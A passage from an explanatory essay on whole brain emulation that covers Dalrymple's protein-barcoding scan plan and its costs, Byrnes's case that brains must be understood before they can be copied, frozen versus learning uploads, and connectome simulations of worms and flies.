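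- In serial barcoding, the technician washes out one set of tags, adds another and takes new images. With four colours, ten rounds would cover 40 proteins, provided the tissue survived the washing.
- In parallel barcoding, several dyes joined together form a single tag, and each protein gets its own combination. Five dyes, each present or absent, give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. A receptor is so small that the dyes have to form one molecule, and Dalrymple admitted that chemistry was his weakness.

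Dalrymple thought the expansion plan was most likely to fail because nobody could barcode enough proteins this way. He put the chance that neural membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70 percent, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30 percent. Thiergart had pointed out that glia can affect synapses and how fast neurons conduct signals, so the argument from speed might not rule them out. Dalrymple replied that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that the scan would capture them anyway.

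### Deducing and guessing

Dalrymple's main objection to copies trained on recordings is that nobody can predict what they will do outside their data. Thiergart raised the same worry in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* about a network trained to predict brain activity, and Dalrymple agreed. He thought brain activity was slightly better training data than words, but the network would still have only examples to learn from, and its behavior beyond them would depend on the biases of its design. He argued that a scan captures data "logically upstream" of everything the nervous system computes, so a computer could use the wiring, the proteins and the laws governing them to deduce what the brain would do next, however unusual the situation.

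The man who hands in lost wallets always has in his brain the circuits that determine what he would do if nobody were watching, so a complete scan would include them.

The claim is too strong, because somebody has to supply the laws. When the host asked Dalrymple what he would do with a billion dollars, his list included a machine-learning team to learn how an annotated scan translates into equations for the brain's activity. In his talk, too, AI fills in parameters from the scanning data. This is still guessing from examples, but the examples are much better. A brain contains vast numbers of synapses of every common type, and experimenters can put a piece of living tissue into whatever conditions they like, including strange ones, which they cannot do with a person's moral life. The scanning approach replaces one hard inference about the whole person with many easier ones about the parts,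 but it works only if the errors in the parts don't add up to a different person.

Dalrymple proposed testing the inference on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built only from the scan reproduced the recording. The test could be quick to repeat. But an organoid doesn't do anything, as the host noted, so a match would show only that the model had the activity right. An uploaded worm could be tested for foraging habits it had learned before the upload. Another participant feared that researchers with this much data would end up endlessly adjusting parameters, and that good fits would hide bad models.

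Scanning also has a practical advantage over recording neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly one percent of the brain, and they expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Preserved tissue does not have to be kept alive, so a laboratory can take as long as it needs to scan it.

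### Two prices for a human brain

When the host pressed him during the dialogue, Dalrymple worked out the arithmetic behind his cost figures. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. He would expand the tissue 11-fold in each dimension, which multiplies its volume by 11³, or 1,331, to produce 1.9 cubic metres of gel. He then compared two instruments, allowing each ten years to image the gel. A light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin plane of the gel at a time. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and each of its beamlines can serve as a separate imaging station.

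| | Light-sheet microscope | Synchrotron beamline |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cubic millimetre | about 28 hours | 1 minute, after a tenfold speed-up |
| Total instrument time | 6 million years | about 3,000 years |
| Instruments needed for a ten-year scan | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

A beamline costs 50 times as much as a microscope but works well over a thousand times as fast, because X-rays penetrate deep into tissue. Dalrymple's estimate assumes a tenfold speed-up that he expected from further research but that had not yet happened. Without it, the synchrotron total would be about $30 billion. He also rounded in his own favour, giving 3,000 years of beam time when the sum comes to about 3,600. Both totals leave out research and operating costs.

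The microscope figure is also less certain than it looks, because manufacturing on such a large scale usually gets cheaper with practice. At one per square metre, the 600,000 microscopes would fill a hall 780 metres on each side. One participant suggested that the price per unit might fall by 20 percent with every doubling of the number built. If that held from the first $200,000 microscope, all 600,000 would cost about $2.4 billion. That is surely too optimistic, because manufacturers have already built many such microscopes and made the easiest savings. Still, mass production could save as much as switching to X-rays.

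The cost helped persuade others to take the opposite approach. In a comment on *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, a member of the Lo-Fi Uploading group cited davidad's "enormous cost estimates" as one reason to skip low-level neuroscience and aim directly at a functional equivalent.

### Can shape reveal the proteins?

A synchrotron can image the brain's shapes quickly but can hardly distinguish one protein from another. Visible-light microscopy can tag proteins with many dyes that glow in different colours, but few chemical elements would serve as distinct tags under X-rays. The beam also has a single wavelength, and the image shows only how much of it passes through, so even a few separate tags would push the limits of the method. The $3 billion scan would therefore be enough only if a modeller could work out the protein densities from what X-rays show, mainly the size of each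 synapse and the type of each cell.

Dalrymple proposed imaging samples from every area of the brain with expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, to get both the shape and the receptor densities of the same synapses. Researchers would use this data to learn a "Rosetta stone" for each type of cell, a rule for translating shape into protein densities. A fair test would apply these rules to samples that weren't used to fit them, preferably from other people's brains, and compare the predicted densities with the measured ones. If the rules worked, researchers would need the slow microscopes only for samples and could scan the rest of the brain with X-rays. They would still need some barcoding, because they couldn't check the predictions without seeing the receptors.

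Synapse size could predict receptor density well on average and still miss differences that store a person's memories. Suppose it predicts 80 percent of the variation. The remaining 20 percent might be harmless noise, or it might reflect what that particular person had learned. A copy built from the predictions would give each synapse the receptor density typical for its size, which could destroy the memories the copy is supposed to keep.

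This shortcut makes Dalrymple's plan a form of lo-fi uploading, since it fills in unmeasured details from other tissue. Thiergart similarly suggested scanning only part of the tissue and using a generative model to fill the gaps. Researchers would then compare the result with recordings of living tissue to find out how much they could leave unscanned.

### Slow chemistry

The argument from speed applies to fast thinking, but people often decide slowly what they value. Tsvi objected in a comment on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* that most of what we care about in a mind involves reactions lasting more than five minutes, not three seconds. Over minutes and hours, chemicals have time to diffuse and cells have time to make new proteins.

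Another commenter gave an example from *C. elegans*, citing the textbook *Principles of Neural Design*. The worm can change a temperature setting that guides its behaviour by adjusting the signalling inside a neuron, which requires new protein and takes several hours. As far as the commenter understood, the proteins involved are separate from those in the membrane, so a scan of the worm's membranes and synapses would miss something it had learned.

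Part of Dalrymple's argument still holds. Chemistry that takes hours barely changes during a two-second thought, so a model can treat it as fixed for that long. But the fixed value still influences the thought, so the scan must capture it. A barcoded scan will detect the result if slow chemistry acts by adding receptors or altering channels, but it will miss a value stored inside the cell, and the copy will then start with the wrong one. A copy without the slow processes also would not change with experience as a person does. Dalrymple accepted that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

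How much this matters in humans depends on how much of their learning resembles the worm's. A podcast from The Transmitter (2025) featured the computational neuroscientist Gabriele Scheler, who is building a model of the neuron that includes computation inside the cell, down to the nucleus, as well as the spikes it exchanges with other neurons. The host grouped her with three earlier guests, Randy Gallistel, David Glanzman and Hessam Akhlaghpour. Their view is not the usual one, and most models of neurons still leave out the cell's interior. But if they are right about even part of human memory, barcoding every protein in the membrane would not be enough to copy it.

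### Scanning in 2025 and 2026

Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes took a year to image the specimen, which was the size of a poppy seed. At that rate of about 24,000 neurons per microscope per year, imaging the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 3.6 million years of microscope time, even if human neurons were as small as a fly's.

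The main expense, though, is paying people to find and correct the mistakes software makes when it traces each neuron through the images. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for this proofreading. Dalrymple's totals therefore covered only the smaller part of the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of a reconstructed neuron at $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

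E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make proofreading unnecessary with a method called PRISM. It also uses barcodes, but to identify cells. Genetic labelling makes neurons produce different combinations of protein tags, which antibodies then stain in different colours. If the software loses an axon at a gap in the images, it can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side. E11 Bio (2024) expected this to make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report a pilot study on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. PRISM made automatic tracing of labelled neurons eight times as accurate. Using the method for human uploading would be awkward, because only living cells can make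 the tags, so the subject would need gene therapy before death.

Max Schons, who worked on the report with Zanichelli, argues in the Asimov Press essay that PRISM, 20-fold expansion and PATHFINDER, a new AI proofreading tool from Google, could together produce a complete map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. At that rate, around $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. This happens to equal Dalrymple's total, but it includes the tracing. Scaling by volume instead gives about $280 billion, since a human brain is some 2,800 times the size of a mouse's. Both figures extrapolate from a mouse project that nobody has completed. Storing the data would also be a burden, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain, against one exabyte for a mouse. New compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times.

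Imaging funding is still modest by these standards. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock now wants to use the technology across biology. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", which makes Dalrymple's date of 2040 look early.

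Progress on identifying proteins matters more for Dalrymple's argument than any of these prices, and some progress has been made. PRISM's pilot imaged 23 channels of barcode tags and synaptic markers in one piece of tissue, which approaches the dozens of proteins he wanted to distinguish. *Seeing more in expansion microscopy* (Michalowski, 2025) describes work from Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT that shows sets of different proteins, including several found at synapses, in mouse brain tissue expanded about 18-fold. According to preLights' *Thousandfold expansion microscopy*, a newer technique enlarges samples a thousandfold in each dimension, enough to make individual proteins visible. A human brain expanded that much would fill 1.4 million cubic metres, so the technique is only practical for small samples.

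The Rosetta stone experiment needs only small samples, but predicting behaviour from protein densities requires scarcer tissue that researchers recorded while it was alive and then mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine structure and activity from the same individual "exceptionally rare", and say that the few that exist often lack the molecular detail a model would need.

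## The case that a brain must be understood before it can be copied

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what particular brain circuits are for, argues that researchers will have to understand how brains work before they can copy one. He doubts that they could reproduce a person just by working out how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connecting billions of model neurons according to a brain scan, and running the model, even if they had plenty of tissue that had been recorded alive and then mapped.

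### Two ways to write the program

Byrnes contrasts two routes that share an expensive first step, scanning a human connectome and collecting whatever other data researchers can get. On the route he expects to fail, experimenters then measure neurons and organoids until they can predict each cell's output from its input. The finished program would be a huge list of every neuron's properties and the type of each of its synapses, and researchers could build it without knowing what any of them were for.

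He prefers a route in which researchers first reverse-engineer the brain, working out what its circuits do and how. The program would then resemble an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning rules and variables with names like "value function". The scan would add huge, illegible tables that hold one person's experience, beliefs and desires. If researchers found along the way that the scan had missed something essential, they would go back and measure it.

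This second program belongs near the top of the 2008 ladder, where a model needs little biological detail but a lot of insight. It would model cells coarsely but would still need a detailed record of what the person had learned.

For the opposing view, Byrnes quotes the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that evolution designed brains to process signals robustly, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in the cell. He says this isolation has allowed engineers to build artificial ears and eyes. He also argues that because a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain with proportionally more resources. The ear is a slightly awkward example, though, because engineers knew what an ear is supposed to do before they built a replacement.

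Computing speed is another problem. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* claims that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time by simulating its individual transistors. Programmers who emulate old machines can ignore the transistors only because they know what the transistors are for.

Byrnes would like to be wrong that a brain must be understood before it can be copied, because he considers copying with understanding more dangerous than copying without it. People who understood a copy could give it a larger cortex or replace its drives, whereas a copy that nobody understood would be hard to alter.

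### What the examples show

His first example is breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect these cells, and Gareth Leng and other physiologists spent decades trying to find out how they synchronise. Leng's 2008 computer model finally reproduced the pulses. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread to neighbouring cells.

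A connectome would show no link between these neurons. Dalrymple's argument from the speed of thought doesn't exclude the chemistry, because the pulses come minutes apart. Yet someone who only wanted to reproduce what the cells do would need just one rule, to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Byrnes concludes that describing a circuit's function can be far easier than rebuilding the circuit from its parts, even when researchers know exactly what they are trying to rebuild.

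A second example concerns timing. An animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), whose work Byrnes cites, found two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would be baffled by data from these cells. Byrnes doesn't mind if uploads never develop food aversions, but he suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to use if you last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday. He remembers reading about a mechanism for this but could not find the paper, so this is a guess.

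Other examples concern how many kinds of part a brain has. In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite. In the region that keeps the body's daily clock, glial cells called astrocytes switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm and influence when the animal is active. Byrnes thinks a brain may have about as many kinds of part as it has different circuits. People who want to copy a brain without understanding it tend to assume that a few kinds of part form a great many circuits, which would make the parts the smaller job. Byrnes also argues that the number of circuits can't exceed the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and these must build the rest of the body too. But the same genes also have to specify the parts, so this limit suggests that both jobs are finite and doesn't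 show which is easier.

Metabotropic receptors are another problem for Dalrymple's plan. Some other receptors let ions into the cell immediately and are easy to model, but metabotropic receptors set off a chain of reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, the chain may change which genes are active, which chemicals the cell makes or how its synapses learn, over almost any length of time. A barcoded scan could count these receptors without showing what they set off. Byrnes also thinks that cells store some information in the nucleus. He accepts the conventional view that human learning happens mainly at synapses, but doubts that a copy could ignore the nucleus altogether and still behave correctly.

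Byrnes's lobster example partly counts against him. About thirty neurons control the rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach, and biologists have long had their complete wiring diagram. According to a passage he quotes from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which he warns he has not checked, biologists still do not fully understand how the circuit works after decades of recording and modelling it. The same neuron can also behave differently in different animals. This counts against trying to assemble a brain from its parts, but reverse engineering has not succeeded here either. Byrnes could reply, as with oxytocin, that one need only describe the rhythm. That works for a stomach because the rhythm is visible, but nobody has a comparable description of what the circuits behind fairness or compassion compute, and a copy must get those circuits right to keep human values.

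The lobster example does support his point about checking. He writes that until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Without understanding what a missing ingredient does, a modeller can only keep adding detail, rather than judge whether leaving it out matters or find a substitute. Even a good match may not show that an emulation is adequate, because scientists do not agree on what a "good enough" emulation is, as one researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute.

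Byrnes's remaining example is the failure to upload the worm *C. elegans*, though he admits that he doesn't know the details. Dalrymple, who worked on the worm himself, knows them well and was still hopeful about uploading humans. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he listed finishing the worm among the projects he would fund with a billion dollars. A commenter there agreed about the project but wanted it done before anyone moved on to larger brains, because nobody can tell in advance which details are safe to ignore. Dalrymple's optimism shows that someone who knows the failure well need not find it decisive, but it isn't evidence that the obstacles are small.

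The Lo-Fi Uploading group drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the member who wanted to skip low-level neuroscience proposed replacing it with distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another system does. Enough well-chosen inputs and outputs indirectly encode a system's structure, so a network trained on a mouse's life should recover part of the structure of the mouse's brain. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's parameters from a scan. The commenter says this requires no neuroscience, "strictly speaking", but that neuroscience should guide the choice of architecture to make training practical. The proposal therefore still needs some understanding of brains, though much less than Byrnes wants.

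### From data to parameters

Randal Koene, who had complained that the 2008 report dealt almost entirely with acquiring data, argued at the 2024 Berkeley workshop that the next step, turning a connectome into a model that runs, is missing. Rao reports that Koene calls this the "translation challenge." A scan shows a synapse's size and position, but a model needs numbers for how strongly the synapse acts, how quickly it tires and how it changes with use. Most of those numbers aren't visible in the images. Rao lists the translation problem alongside imaging and data storage as a bottleneck for hi-fi uploading.

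Koene once put more weight on the idea that a modeller who knew the basic mechanisms and scanned enough could assemble a working brain. He has since called this a bit naive, because it assumes that the modeller has collected the right data and chosen the right model. Testing those assumptions requires knowledge of how brains work. Before anyone can ask whether a model matches a particular person's hippocampus, they must be able to tell whether it works like a human hippocampus. On this view, the modeller must understand a great deal about brains in general, but need not understand the particular person, whose details can come from the scan.

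To make progress measurable, Koene proposes test cases with known answers, starting with simple systems and working up. He eventually aims to model one particular animal and have the model reproduce a memory the animal had. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* describes a similar exercise suggested by Sandberg, the "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional tissue, and generate a fake scan. A second team would then try to recover the computation from the scan. This would test the translation methods cheaply, but it would cover only the biology that the designers thought to include. If a scan of real tissue left out something like the oxytocin neurons' chemistry, this test would not reveal the omission.

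Researchers can already infer some of a synapse's function from its structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that this recovers only one electrical property, and that the changes neurons undergo over minutes, hours and days would be much harder to infer. A copy needs those changes in order to learn.

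### Copies that cannot learn

Learning is the hardest thing to copy without understanding, because a scan doesn't show the rules by which synapses change. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, one can split the brain's state x into its fast activity, a, and the strengths of its synapses, w:

a(t+1) = f(I, a(t), w(t)),  w(t+1) = h(a(t), w(t))

A modeller who doesn't know *h* can leave it out and keep *w* at its scanned value. The result is a frozen copy. It can think, because *a* still changes, but its thoughts don't change it lastingly.

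Dalrymple expects early uploads to be like this and has compared them to the amnesic patient H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated H.M.'s epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could converse and remember his childhood, but he soon forgot new people and events. A frozen copy would learn even less than H.M., who could still acquire some skills through practice, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, because the rest of his brain went on changing.

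In the comments on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Byrnes argued that frozen copies would add little to what AI could already do. People can answer questions about an upside-down purple tree, an idea new to them, by combining things they already know. This requires no permanent change to any synapse, and in his opinion GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did it about as well as a human. But GPT-4 could not figure things out over hours, days and weeks, which he thought required lasting changes to synapses.

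Another commenter offered a test case based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, whose problems GPT-4 could not solve. Suppose someone copied a gold medallist about to enter the exam room and froze the copy. The commenter guessed that the frozen copy would do about as well as the original, because the medallist Neel Nanda had once described something like introspecting hard until answers suddenly appeared.

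Byrnes conceded that it might, but he thought most of the figuring out had happened earlier, in the weeks and months of training that made the student good at such problems. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge, so it would not write the groundbreaking papers that Witten does.

The medallist and the physicist show that the usefulness of a frozen copy depends heavily on the job. The copy keeps whatever its subject had mastered by the day of the scan, which is enough for an exam or for judging a difficult case in a familiar field. It is least useful for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, but AI safety researchers wanted uploads mostly for those problems.

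Dalrymple answered that frozen copies might be enough if factored cognition works, meaning that people can solve a long problem by splitting it into short steps, each done by someone with no memory of the others. Every copy would start from the same saved state, read a question and some notes, write its answer, and stop. It could pass parts of its question to further copies. Dalrymple was very unsure whether this would work. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, thinks a copy that couldn't form new memories would be useless for reducing the risk from AI.

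The scheme might fail if the copies take too long to read the notes. Suppose a problem needs 100 hours of thought and each copy works for ten minutes. If the copies could spend all their time on new work, 600 would be enough. If each needed eight minutes to read the notes, only two would remain for new work and the job would take 3,000 copies. If understanding the notes took longer than ten minutes, no number of copies would be enough. The worst case for this method is the kind of learning Byrnes had in mind, in which a specialist takes weeks to absorb a new theory.

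Frozen copies may fail in less than ten minutes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that a model with only the electrical activity would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds. A commenter on it suggests combining these copies through factored cognition. Another commenter asks whether any feasible arrangement of 30-second humans could achieve anything decisive within five years, and how they would improve on a modern AI that can run for much longer.

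### What frozen copies would compete with

A frozen medallist would have beaten the best AI of 2023 at olympiad problems, but by 2025 it would have had little to add. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

AI systems can also handle longer jobs. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length grew from a few minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for the best models of late 2025. Most of these tasks involve software, so the figures don't apply directly to physics or philosophy.

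Byrnes thought that the ability to do research depended on learning over weeks. Language models don't learn this way either, because developers normally leave their parameters unchanged while they are in use. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes them as virtuosos at applying existing human knowledge, and distinguishes this from figuring out something new. A frozen copy would have the same strength and, in Byrnes's view, the same weakness. The essay itself predicts that a human copy that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, so a frozen copy would be worth building only if it did something that AI doesn't already do.

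The frozen copy would be at a disadvantage to a language model on long jobs. A language model can consult any part of a very long text while it works. The frozen copy would have to read the text at human speed, or some multiple of it, and would forget the beginning before reaching the end. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations, including ones distilled into smaller networks, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, the best remaining reason to build a frozen copy is that people might trust its judgement more than an AI's. Short judgements about right and wrong need little new learning, provided the copy can understand the situation.

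### Copies that can learn

Freezing does have one advantage. A frozen copy starts every session with the same values, so tests of its character stay relevant for as long as anyone uses it. A copy that learns might pass every test on its first day and have different values a year later.

An imperfect learning rule is one possible cause. A modeller who doesn't know how human synapses change can use a substitute from machine learning that makes the copy competent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that such a copy might be just like a human for 30 seconds, then gradually become alien as it learned in an inhuman way. The speed of this change would depend on the kind of error. If the rule pushed some value in a random direction each day, the typical shift after 100 days would be about ten times the daily one, because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel.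 If it always pushed the same way, perhaps by giving rewards slightly too much weight, the shift would be 100 times the daily one. It would be hard to tell the two kinds of error apart in a short test.

Even a perfect learning rule would not prevent drift, since people's values change too. A faithful copy running as software would change as the original person would have in the same strange situation, so it might meet the definition of a good copy and still alarm everyone else. The copy could also edit itself. According to the same essay, it might accidentally damage its values while trying to become more intelligent, or great power might corrupt it, though careful safeguards could probably prevent this.

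Maria Avramidou's talk at the Berkeley workshop was about how a population of uploads can drift even if no individual copy changes. As Rao summarises it, she applies evolutionary theory to emulations by treating them as replicators, or things that make copies of themselves. Those whose traits lead to more copies become more common, whether or not the traits are good. Suppose 1 percent of uploads are eager to be duplicated and double in number every month, while the rest are hesitant and grow by half each month. The eager ones make up 24 percent of the population after a year and 91 percent after two.

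Freezing the copies would stop this kind of drift only if they all came from the same person, because selection can act on any differences between them. If copies of one person began to learn, their different experiences would create new differences for selection to act on.

Money could create the pressure. Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) predicted that investors would pay for large numbers of uploads once the uploads could do productive work, even with crude artificial eyes and fingers. Employers would then presumably duplicate the most profitable workers, who may not be the kindest. But Hanson assumed a world without AI. If AI systems do most intellectual work more cheaply, mass-producing uploads will be less profitable, and whoever runs them for other reasons will have more control over which ones are copied.

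Avramidou thinks people can use that control. Since selection depends on the environment, she suggests shaping the environment so that the traits that spread also benefit biological humans. She also asks what incentives uploads might have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with people. An operator could also limit how much any copy changes, for instance by letting it learn for a week, saving its written work, and then restoring its original state. A shorter period would give its values less time to drift, but would also limit how much it could learn of anything that takes a person months.

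## Does a wiring diagram determine what a brain does?

Every plan that starts from a scan, whether the copy will be frozen or able to learn, depends on working out a brain's activity from its structure. Researchers can already test whether this is possible in small animals whose connectomes have been fully mapped. They simulate the wiring, stimulate the same neurons in the simulation and the living animal, and compare the responses.

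### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) updated the diagram and cautioned that wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how far the worm's signals depart from the diagram.

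They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a beam of light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each of 113 worms still for up to 40 minutes, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the others. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of the tested pairs, or 6 percent, activating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other. The test was strict, and many other pairs showed activity too inconsistent to classify.

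The researchers then simulated the responses that would be expected from the wiring alone. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, estimated from gene expression whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly in the living worm. But the overall match was poor, with an R² below zero, which means the simulation was less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

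To test whether only the connection strengths were wrong, the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection in the simulation to fit the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells until they meet a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and found that the mutants' signals matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it in normal worms strongly affected three types of neuron that, judging by the wiring, should barely have responded. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that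 seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. This probably underestimates how many pairs use neuropeptides, because many others may use both neuropeptides and synapses.

Some of these signals arrive in under a second, which weakens Dalrymple's argument that chemicals have no time to travel beyond a synapse during a fast thought. But a worm's head is tiny, and Randi and colleagues note that peptides might not act as fast or as far in the larger brains of mammals. A peptide released in the human cortex could still reach nearby cells quickly, even if it could not cross the brain. Dalrymple's barcodes might reveal the receptors, but a modeller would also need to know which cells release the matching peptides, and when.

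The experiment has limits. The engineered worms crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signals may not be typical. The same pair of neurons could also respond differently from one trial or animal to the next, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition. And the simulation might have failed because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But some mismatches with the wiring diagram are visible without a simulation, since many pairs of neurons joined directly by synapses showed no response.

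At the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop, Barry Bentley had claimed that synapses connect only about 1 percent of the worm neurons whose activity is correlated, according to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk. The summary gives no data or citation. Even if the figure is right, the other 99 percent need not be communicating outside synapses, because neurons can also influence each other indirectly through chains of synapses. If a neuron drives ten others, and each of those drives ten more, all 110 may become active along with the first, although it connects directly to only ten of them, or 9 percent. Longer chains would lower the share further. In the measurements by Randi and colleagues, the shortest wired path from a stimulated neuron to one that responded averaged 2.1 steps, so indirect influence is common. Their comparison with mutants is much better evidence for signals outside synapses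 than any count of correlated pairs.

On this evidence, simulating the worm still requires measurements of function. When Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm, a simulation built from the neurons' measured responses did better than one built from the wiring. This favours learning from recordings, but the researchers made these recordings by activating each neuron in turn, which nobody could do to a person. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, would supplement the worm's wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves.

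Other studies model only part of the animal. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement, and compares their simulated responses with measured ones. Without a stimulus, the simulated group settles into a state that favours moving forward.

### One equation for a whole fly brain

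The fruit fly has given better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain, using the same simple rules for every one:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i → g_i + w_ji, whenever neuron j fires

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, which drifts back towards its resting value V_rest of −52 millivolts when nothing disturbs it. The input g_i jumps whenever a connected neuron fires, then fades. The constants T and τ, 20 and 5 milliseconds, set how fast the voltage responds and how fast the input fades. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. The size of the jump is

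w_ji = ± W × (number of synapses from j to i)

with a plus sign if neuron j excites others and a minus sign if it inhibits them. With W at 0.275 millivolts, a resting neuron will fire if about 160 excitatory synapses onto it are active at once.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, W. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons strongly excited MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other constants came from earlier work on flies.

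To test the model, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the simulation and in living flies, and checked whether each made the fly extend its proboscis. The simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that worked in living flies, and wrongly picked one that didn't. That result is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95 percent (101 of 106), because most of the types had no effect and answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, the simulation was right 91 percent of the time, or 84 percent without this test.

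The simulation also made a prediction that surprised the researchers. Biologists had thought that certain taste neurons, which respond to low salt, attract flies to food. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both findings.

The result depended heavily on the wiring. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons excited MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation when the wiring was correct. This is good evidence for the scanning view, because the researchers didn't have to build the circuits' functions into the simulation. Someone who shares Byrnes's doubts could answer that the researchers already knew which neurons taste sugar, which motor neuron to watch, and roughly how strongly it should respond, so they could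 tell when the simulation was wrong.

The researchers also used information beyond the wiring. They assigned the plus and minus signs based on predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in a fly, but they assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, with the same wiring, the simulation no longer showed bitter tastes suppressing feeding, and its false alarms in the large test rose from 1 to 16 percent.

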